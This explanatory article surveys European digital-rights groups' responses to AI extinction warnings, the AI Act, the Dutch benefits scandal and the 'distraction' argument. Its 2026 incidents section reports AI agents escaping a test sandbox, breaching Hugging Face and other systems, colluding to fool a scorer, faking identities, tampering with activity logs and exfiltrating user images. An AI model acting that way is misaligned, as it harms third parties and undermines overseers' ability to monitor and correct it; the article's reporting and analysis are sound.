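# How European digital-rights groups have responded to warnings of existential risk from AI

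## The groups and the warnings they answered

A digital-rights group is a non-profit that defends privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and other rights where technology affects them. Since 2023, several such groups in Europe have objected to the prominent warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. AI researchers, company heads and governments have given that warning, and governments have organized summits and set up testing institutes around it. The groups argue, roughly, that AI already does damage, for instance through wrongful accusations, discrimination and surveillance, and that talk of extinction draws attention and power away from the people who suffer it. They differ in how they make this argument and how much they have said. One has published long papers on existential risk, while others have signed a letter or two.

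### The groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of more than 50 non-governmental organisations, plus individual experts, advocates and academics, according to its *Our Network* page. The MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms* describes them as working on secure networks, state surveillance, the regulation of online platforms and the governance of AI. Organisations can belong as Members, which vote at the general assembly and have an equal voice in the network's political positions, as Affiliates, which are on their way to full membership, or as Observers, which may join the discussions but have no vote. All of them accept rules on who may speak in EDRi's name, so an opinion that a member publishes is the member's own.

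In September 2026 EDRi listed Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Open Rights Group and Privacy International as Members, and the human-rights organisation Amnesty International as an Observer. It did not list AlgorithmWatch in any category, although AlgorithmWatch has drafted joint statements with EDRi and has written more about extinction warnings than any other group named here. AlgorithmWatch's papers give only its own view.

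AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, researches and reports on automated decision-making and lobbies for regulation. Its subjects include decisions about welfare payments, credit scores, police reports and students' education. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Oliver Marsh, who was the group's head of tech research, lists these as areas where people with little power bear the consequences of a machine's mistake. Access Now is an international organisation with an office in Brussels, where Daniel Leufer, its lead on emerging technologies, works mainly on AI, facial recognition and biometrics (identifying people by their physical features).

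Three British groups also took part. Open Rights Group campaigns in the United Kingdom for privacy and free expression online, partly through the courts. ARTICLE 19 defends free expression and access to information internationally. Warwick CIM's *Digital Rights* describes Privacy International as using legal challenges and research to oppose surveillance by governments and companies. The UK had left the EU before the AI Act was proposed, but it hosted the first AI safety summit, which gave these groups their own reason to speak.

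### The warnings of 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Even a disaster that killed a hundred million people would fall outside this definition if the survivors could rebuild.

The best-known argument for putting AI in this class starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or disputed category of AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. If a company built such a system, the system could do AI research itself, and its successors might soon surpass people at nearly everything, a level usually called "superintelligence". If the successors' goals differed from what people want, people might be unable to correct them or switch them off. Critics contest every step. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's position paper of September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp object to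 the first step, the arrival of AGI, because the argument treats it as inevitable. AI could also cause a catastrophe without AGI if someone used a capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, the leading model of the American company OpenAI in the spring of 2023, was a frontier model then but no longer is. Rules for frontier AI concern only the handful of companies that build such models. Software that scores welfare claimants for possible fraud, a typical subject for a digital-rights group, is usually far from the frontier.

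In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders among the signatories in March. The total later passed 30,000, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). That paper treats the details of the dispute over the letter as less important than the new conflict that the dispute revealed between people most worried about the existing social effects of AI and people most worried about its possible future dangers. It calls the conflict "identity-based", meaning that people had begun to take sides as members of a group.

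The second warning was a single sentence, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates to 30 May 2023. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By Goudarzi's count, more than 350 people had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so the heads of three leading AI companies had signed.

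The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* gives no mechanism and asks for no particular law. According to its preamble, the statement is deliberately short because people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and a short text would let them do so together. The brevity also left critics to guess what the signatories wanted governments to do. Individual researchers objected at once, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Deborah Raji, both quoted in Vice. European groups took up the subject after this argument had begun.

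By September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, had repeated the words of the May statement, which Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls with disapproval in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to find the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The countries present agreed a declaration on the first day. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), writing from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, welcomed it as international agreement that frontier systems carry significant risks, with catastrophic harm possible if developers neglect safety. The UK and the US also announced AI safety institutes,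 state bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to block a product. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals had written to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to call it a missed opportunity, as Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reported.

### The AI Act

By then the groups were already busy with the EU AI Act, a regulation, which means an EU law that applies directly in every member state. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. The Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct. It allows "high-risk" uses, for example in welfare or transport, if the systems meet set standards. For most other uses it requires nothing, or only some transparency,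 so that people know they are dealing with a machine. According to EDRi's *AI* page, the political deal on the text came on 8 December 2023 and the European Parliament's approval on 13 March 2024. The final Act also puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk.

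The 2021 draft dealt with facial recognition in public places, policing, education and border control, all subjects these groups had worked on for years. Access Now and EDRi had already called for binding rules with clear limits instead of ethics guidelines in a joint piece from October 2020, listed on Access Now's *Ella Jakubowska* page. The draft disappointed them. Sarah Chander, who led EDRi's work on the Act, said in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center* that the draft put the needs of businesses before those of people.

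On 30 November 2021 a coalition of 115 organisations published nine demands (the text that Amnesty International (2021) hosts counts 114). EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were among the ten drafters. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* summarises what they wanted:

- bans on biometric identification at a distance in public places, on emotion recognition, on systems that predict crime, and on profiling in migration control;
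- a duty on anyone who deploys a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights and publish the result;
- a public register of high-risk uses;
- a right to an explanation and to a judicial remedy for people whom a system affects.

None of the nine demands concerns extinction or loss of control. The coalition objected that the Commission assigned systems to risk categories in advance, although a system's danger also depends on who uses it, on whom and for what. By contrast, under a frontier-safety framing, which focuses policy mainly on severe risks from the most capable models, risk assessment starts from what a model can do.

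On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the Parliament voted to ban most biometric mass surveillance in public, which EDRi called the greatest success so far of its Reclaim Your Face campaign. On 12 July, according to EDRi (2023), the coalition issued a new statement for the final negotiations. The text, available in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, does not mention extinction, but this shows little about the coalition's views because the statement is a list of changes to a bill. The coalition did ask for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, so that the burden would not fall on smaller firms and users downstream. It thus wanted rules for the same companies that worried the safety advocates, but for a different reason. The timing probably explains some of the irritation that followed, because the extinction warnings filled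 the headlines in the months when the groups most needed attention for their own demands.

Fenner, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, analysed the policy and campaign documents of civil-society organisations that tried to influence the Act in her conference paper *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*. She found a split in Brussels between traditional digital-rights groups, which presented fundamental rights as the most pertinent issue, and newer organisations focused specifically on AI, which pressed for measures against existential risk. She attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors. If she is right, part of the disagreement came from what each organisation's history and funding had equipped it to pursue, before anyone weighed the arguments.

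The two sides were never fully separate, though. The Future of Life Institute signed the 2021 statement (it is number 58 on the list), endorsing all nine demands, sixteen months before it published the pause letter. Its name is missing from the July 2023 statement, but so are those of Big Brother Watch and the Chaos Computer Club, which had no part in the extinction warnings, so the absence is poor evidence of a break.

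### Who is on record with what

These groups have said much of this jointly. The joint text that deals most directly with existential risk is a February 2025 opinion piece in *Le Monde*, which the European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) reproduces in English. The piece calls the potential future existential risks of AI "a distraction" and turns at once to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Civic Forum listed all the signatories of the joint statements they published. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, which announces the letter to Sunak, names only some of its signatories.

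| Group | AI Act statement, Nov 2021 | AI Act statement, July 2023 | Letter to Sunak, Oct 2023 | *Le Monde* piece, Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | co-drafted | co-drafted | not among those named | signed |
| AlgorithmWatch | co-drafted | co-drafted | not among those named | signed |
| Access Now | co-drafted | co-drafted | signed | signed |
| Open Rights Group | did not sign | did not sign | co-ordinated | signed |
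| ARTICLE 19 | signed | signed | signed | did not sign |
| Privacy International | signed | signed | signed | did not sign |

A signature on a joint text is weak evidence of what an organisation thinks about any one sentence in it. The *Le Monde* piece also covers data centres, deepfakes, content moderation and the war in Gaza, and a group might have signed because of any of these.

Unlike the other groups, AlgorithmWatch has argued the matter at length under its own name, though the tone varies with the writer. Marsh, writing just after the Bletchley summit, grants that there is nothing wrong in itself with thinking about novel risks, but objects to who gets attention and power as a result. Müller and Spielkamp write that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or even decisively, in present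 choices. Kayser-Bril, the group's head of journalism, is much harsher, describing talk of existential risk as a strategy AI companies use to escape regulation and comparing it with the tobacco industry's methods.

EDRi has no network-wide position on existential risk. The only related statements are the *Le Monde* piece, which its executive director, Claire Fernandez, signed on its behalf, and an opinion article by one of its advisers. The article, *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI* (Jakubowska, 2023), was published four days before the deal on the AI Act. In the first two sentences, Jakubowska complains that promises to solve society's problems and claims about human extinction take attention from "real and present risks". In the rest, she attacks governments that wanted to exempt their own police and migration authorities from the Act. The AI posts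 that EDRi listed between April 2023 and the spring of 2024 have the same priorities: surveillance, national-security exemptions and the course of the negotiations.

Access Now's views are on record mainly in joint letters and statements made around the AI summits. The publications on its *Daniel Leufer* page show its more recent work. In February 2026 it ran a series on the weak security of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and joined a call to keep a transparency rule in the AI Act. In June 2026, with Amnesty International and more than 200 other signatories, it demanded an immediate halt to the use of AI in military targeting. Like the warnings of existential risk, that demand concerns deaths, but in wars already being fought.

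Open Rights Group was the only British group to add its own comment to the letter to Sunak. Its policy manager, Abby Burke, objected to the summit's focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" when British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias through automated decisions.

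## Documented harm and speculative risk

Open Rights Group complained about "apocalyptic risks" while public bodies were already exposing people to error. Its complaint, like most of the other groups' criticism, relied on a distinction between documented harm and speculative risk. A harm is documented when investigators can name or count its victims and trace its cause. A risk is speculative when people infer the harm from a model of the future, a trend or a test. Both terms describe the state of the evidence, not the size or likelihood of the harm.

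Extinction can never be a documented harm, because nobody would be left to document it. A rule that admitted only documented harms would therefore exclude extinction however strong the evidence for the risk. Calling the risk speculative doesn't settle much, and it has to be judged on the quality of the reasoning behind it.

Near misses fall between documented harm and speculative risk. The automated monitor that produced the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) sorts news about AI into incidents, in which a system has done harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. A hazard is therefore a documented event whose potential harm is inferred. The monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

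### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely each childcare benefit application was to be inaccurate. Applications with high risk scores went to an official for review. The model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input, and Amnesty's researchers found that this led to higher scores for applicants without Dutch nationality, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

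The model was also self-learning. It adjusted itself from experience without a programmer making each change, which can entrench a bias. If officials check foreigners more often, they will find more mistakes in foreigners' forms, and a model that learns from those results will select still more foreigners for checks. Deleting the nationality field might not have fixed this, because a model can pick up the same information from a proxy. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code, which looks neutral but may correlate with nationality or ethnicity.

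Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The scandal brought down the Dutch government. One victim, a woman named Leysner, was a student with three children under six when she received a tax bill of more than €100,000. She told Politico, whose 2022 report the AI Incident Database reproduces, that she first thought it was a big mistake. Sorting it out took nine years, during which she suffered depression and burnout and separated from the children's father.

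There are victims, but the cause of the harm is more complicated than the phrase "racist algorithm" suggests. The model selected applications, and officials then stopped payments and demanded money back under very harsh rules. Those rules would have ruined families however the authorities had selected them. It is hard to say how much of any one family's trouble came from the software, but Amnesty's demands addressed that part of the harm. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published on EDRi's site, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva asked for a binding ban on using data about nationality and ethnicity, or proxies for them, when authorities score people as potential crime or fraud suspects.

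The public learned of the model's role in 2019, about six years after its introduction, and Amnesty published its analysis in October 2021. A warning in 2013 that a nationality field would skew the scores would have been correct, but speculative in the sense defined above.

### Three cases in between

Help with biological weapons is the clearest example of a risk that people infer from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February, describes general-purpose systems that can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The experts also found it difficult to judge how much material obstacles still limit novices. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to a model's help. Evidence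 of what models can do is better than a guess about the future, but a person with correct instructions would still have to complete several more steps before harming anyone.

Harm from cyberattacks is better documented. According to the same assessment, criminals and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so the harm from attacks by people using AI counts as documented. AI agents are programs that carry out many steps on a computer without asking a person each time. In February 2026, the risk that agents would start an attack without instructions was still only inferred, but by the end of July such an attack had victims.

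The third case is mass biometric surveillance, such as cameras that identify everyone who crosses a square, which the groups themselves treat as a present harm. Someone the police arrest after a false match is an identifiable victim. But the argument for banning the practice altogether goes well beyond false matches. People who know that a camera can identify them may stay away from a demonstration. This part of the argument is an inference about behaviour, because someone who stays at home leaves no trace for an investigator to find.

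The groups can reasonably reply that identifying people who aren't suspected of anything already infringes their privacy, so the harm is complete when the camera scans the face. This depends on counting an infringement of a right as a harm even when nothing further happens to the person, which European human-rights law generally does. But "documented" then means something rather different in this case than in the Dutch one.

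### If precaution is right for cameras

The groups often want rules before harm has been documented. The bans among the nine demands of November 2021 did not depend on proof that a system had already hurt someone. In June 2026 EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and four other organisations criticised the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), calls the package "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in its subtitle. Because the safeguards did not yet apply, the groups were defending them to prevent harms they expected.

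The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepts that these harms are "real and severe" but criticizes the deal for still permitting emotion recognition against people on the move. The groups thought bans should not be limited to practices that had already caused a scandal.

One objection to this is that if a government may ban a surveillance system because of what the system would probably do, it should be able to restrain an advanced model for the same reason.

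The groups have not answered this in one place in the texts discussed so far, but they have a good answer available. The harms they want to prevent arise in ways everyone can already observe. Police forces misuse databases, and scoring systems pick up prejudice, as the Dutch one did. The measures are also limited. A ban on emotion recognition at borders, for example, takes one tool away from a border agency. An extinction warning has no such limit. If everyone's life is at stake, almost any measure can look proportionate, including secrecy or new powers for the companies and governments that the groups distrust, and such precautions could themselves damage rights.

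Safety advocates can reply that precaution is meant for irreversible harm. A government can try to compensate parents it falsely accused, but it cannot compensate millions of people killed in a pandemic. Some of the mechanisms are also familiar, since people have made biological weapons and broken into power grids without AI. Asking developers to test a model before releasing it resembles the digital-rights groups' own request that authorities assess high-risk systems. Safety advocates can make this case without neglecting people harmed today, and Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing extreme risks and present harms together.

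The safety advocates have the stronger argument on the principle. Someone who supports banning crime prediction before it has harmed anyone cannot consistently reject rules for advanced models merely because there are no victims yet. The digital-rights groups are more convincing on what a precautionary rule should look like. Anyone who proposes one should be able to name the mechanism of harm, give evidence for its steps, and suggest a measure that fits. Warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks meet that standard reasonably well. Warnings about extinction by a superintelligence meet it much less well, because several of the steps involve systems that do not exist and numerical estimates of the likelihood rest largely on personal judgement.

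The objection applies most to people who use "speculative" to dismiss everything on the safety advocates' list at once. It does not really apply to AlgorithmWatch, which in its September 2025 position paper rejects AGI "as the sole focus" but holds that highly capable models already require urgent governance.

### "Speculative" in 2023 and in 2026

In the spring of 2023, many people, a lot of them in the United States, were contrasting speculative risks from AI with present harms. An essay in Undark set "speculative future risks" against "concrete immediate harms". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, contrasted hypothetical existential risks with harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The European groups used similar phrases. It was fair at the time to call attacks by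 AI systems acting on their own speculative, because nobody could point to a comparable case.

Even the February 2026 assessment described loss of control as a future risk. It used the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It added that these capabilities were improving and that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability from testers.

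In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents left the environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained limited private data. Some agents copied private evaluation data to a public page. They also took control of a customer's application on another company's cloud service. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said the agents took actions "that no human directed".

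OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, these agents were only trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

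Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked a check that the agents were trying to defeat. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the target was probably out of bounds, but continued.

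The evidence has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their saying so. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and they did not check OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI is not the only source for the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, which seriously weakens the theory that the affair was a publicity stunt. The German commentator Weiß (2026) rejected that theory in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* and complained that cynical readings distract from the risks of AI, the reverse of the groups' usual complaint.

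In a second case, on 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) discovered that agents in one of its routine tests had taken "unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations", according to a statement reproduced by Digital Trends. Most of the behaviour came from another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent had created fake online identities to gain access to secure systems, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026). The institute had given the models internet access and relaxed some protections, but it had never told them to target anyone real. It could not establish whether the agents had registered that they were outside the simulation. Because both companies' models had crossed such boundaries within weeks, the Institute for Security and Technology asks in *What We Knew Would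 Happen Is Happening* (2026) whether the leading laboratories have passed a common capability threshold.

AI agents also misused a European site, DseWiki, which programmers maintain together in German. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents there, as ČT24's *Roj umělých inteligencí napadl německý web* reported from Reuters. The agents had used the site in the spring to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide the cheating. The researchers linked them to OpenAI through user names, server logs and later visits by OpenAI staff. OpenAI at first declined to comment on a study it had not seen. Asked about the case in September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*.

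The disclosure closest to the digital-rights groups' traditional work came later that month. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, citing the BBC, reported that OpenAI had found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company conceded that this did not justify what the agents had done. Constantin (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, that the company expected to disclose further cases, none as severe as those already public.

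### What follows for extinction

There are now documented cases of AI agents harming people by acting without authorisation. Anyone who still calls this harm speculative is relying on evidence from 2023. But the damage so far is modest. People lost some private data and control of their own servers or website, and others had to clean up. What the Dutch tax authorities did was far worse for the individuals affected.

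The agents also did not need a grand aim to do what they did. Even the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter (*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*) that they were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was slow to notice, but it could stop the runs once it did. The Commission's spokesman spoke of "loss of control", but the incident did not meet the stricter definition in the February assessment, because people could regain control and did.

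The incidents support one premise of the extinction argument, that capable systems may pursue a goal by means their makers did not want, even when the systems' generated reasoning mentions the prohibition. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own activity, which, if successful, would make monitors that rely on those records less useful. The argument also requires that people cannot correct the systems at all and that the systems' goals lead them to harm humanity as a whole. Nothing that happened in 2026 documents either condition. Extinction risk therefore remains speculative, though the argument for it now starts from observed behaviour.

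The incidents also fit what critics of the extinction warnings had argued from the start. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In *Fortune*, Ahmed (2026) objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it obscures the failure to set safe limits for the models. Both points are sound, but neither makes the agents' behaviour less worrying. In the Dutch case, too, the authorities were responsible for the model, but investigators still had to find out what it did. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

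AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have commented on the incidents by early October 2026. Its position paper came out ten months before the Hugging Face attack, and the joint paper on the Omnibus a month before.

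## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harm

A warning can be well reasoned and still do damage if it pulls people away from something that needs them more. Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the one-sentence extinction statement and collect signatures for it, write that this was the objection they heard most often. Its usual name is the distraction argument: attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or law devoted to present harms. The groups mostly put it in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

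1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Extinction warnings take a growing share of them.
3. That share comes from work on present harms, and not from something else.
4. The loss is not repaid, for instance through a wider interest in AI that the warnings stir up.

If all four hold, the warnings leave people whom AI already harms with less help than they would otherwise have had.

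Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and in 2023 the second was obviously true of newspapers and summits. The disagreement is about the other two. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. The total attention people give to AI's effects on society may be fixed, so that each new article about extinction means one fewer about bias. Or the warnings may make people care more about AI's effects in general, so that bias and surveillance also get more attention. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies are with the safety side, thinks only evidence can decide between them.

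Coverage of present harms can grow even as its share of all coverage of AI's dangers shrinks. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month on the dangers of AI, two about extinction and eight about present harms. After the warnings it prints twenty-five, ten about extinction and fifteen about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 percent to 60 percent, but the number of articles about them has almost doubled.

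Calling extinction warnings a distraction also implies that extinction risk deserves less attention than it gets. Whether it does depends on how likely extinction is.

Claims that extinction warnings divert public attention, money or legislative time need to be assessed separately, because readers and editors decide what gets attention, foundations and treasuries decide what gets money, and ministers and members of parliament decide what gets legislative time. Voters may worry about biased welfare software as much as ever while negotiators spend the last night of talks on a bill discussing frontier models. A parliament may pass a good law on police cameras in the same year that the group that campaigned for it loses its main grant. Evidence that the warnings divert one of the three resources is therefore weak evidence that they divert the other two.

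### The account by Richards and colleagues

The fullest account of how the distraction would happen comes from outside the digital-rights groups, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. Three of the four are professors at universities in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

They begin by noting that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to gather around one subject. They argue that a danger that would kill everybody is so severe in theory that it can distort public understanding, research funding, companies' priorities and regulation. They conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily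 implies" taking attention and resources from privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions, AI's effects on workers, and misuse by authoritarian governments.

They also describe problems that could arise within a law. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the danger is a system beyond human control, but they may also hinder transparency or action against monopolies. A questionnaire about how researchers' work adds to extinction risk may displace questions about whether their results are reproducible or their models amplify bias. These examples are more convincing than the general claim because they show how the harm would happen. The first, though, is a conflict between two policies rather than a distraction, since it would remain even if legislators had unlimited time.

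Their boldest claim is that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known risks, but "the converse is not true". They argue that a rogue AI could kill everyone only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as fully automating the economy or giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction. In their view, people who work on manipulation or military AI today would be guarding those checkpoints anyway. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it could probably manipulate the people guarding them. The original claim also assumes that people notice a checkpoint when they reach it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, even though its agents were far from superintelligent.

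The essay is milder than its title. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue and object only to ranking the risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They grant that talk of a rogue superintelligence can draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, which is close to the spillover that the fourth premise rules out. "Necessarily" is also too strong, because a government could make time for frontier AI by doing less on an unrelated subject, such as farm subsidies.

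### How the groups put it

The *Le Monde* piece, which appeared days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, concludes that extinction warnings distract from present harm but omits most of the premises. It points out that AI already affects vulnerable people, but that does not show that the warnings took anything away from them. The European Civic Forum text opens with a different competing concern, economic gain. It says political leaders ignore civil society and see AI "solely through the prism of growth, productivity gains, and profit".

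Later in the text, the signatories make the same kind of argument against attempts to repair biased software. They write that even if developers mitigated the biases, focusing on predictive tools would distract from broader prison reform. Someone could make the same argument against much digital-rights work, and it is easy to make when nobody has to show that anything was lost.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper gives more detail on how the loss happens. Müller and Spielkamp write that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They point to the $336 million that the American funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and warn that risks such as emotional manipulation of users can be neglected when extinction research takes a large part of the money. They also come closest to addressing the fourth premise.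 They concede that work on accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argue that this breaks down once one side treats extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. Their objection is therefore to this ranking of problems, and a warning without it might do no harm.

Kayser-Bril applies the argument to lawmaking. He notes that official papers on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and one by the European Commission from 2021, never mentioned societal collapse. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after she took up the extinction warning. He implies a connection between the two but does not state one. Open Rights Group and Jakubowska of EDRi complain instead that the warnings draw attention away from present harm.

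### Testing public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the largest test of this argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online panel Prolific, none of whom took part in more than one experiment. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

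One group read five headlines with short lead texts that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

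The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3). If the distraction argument held for these readers, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings. The adjusted p-value corrects for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested together, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

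| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
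| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Only one of these effects remains significant after the correction, and it is a rise. The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is more relevant to the groups. After reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred, as the distraction argument predicts, though the result narrowly misses significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Based on the p-value, the effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small fall remains possible but one as large as in Study 2 looks unlikely. Study 2 was the only one with British participants, and none of the three studies recruited in an EU country.

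In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. This was true even of those who had just read about extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

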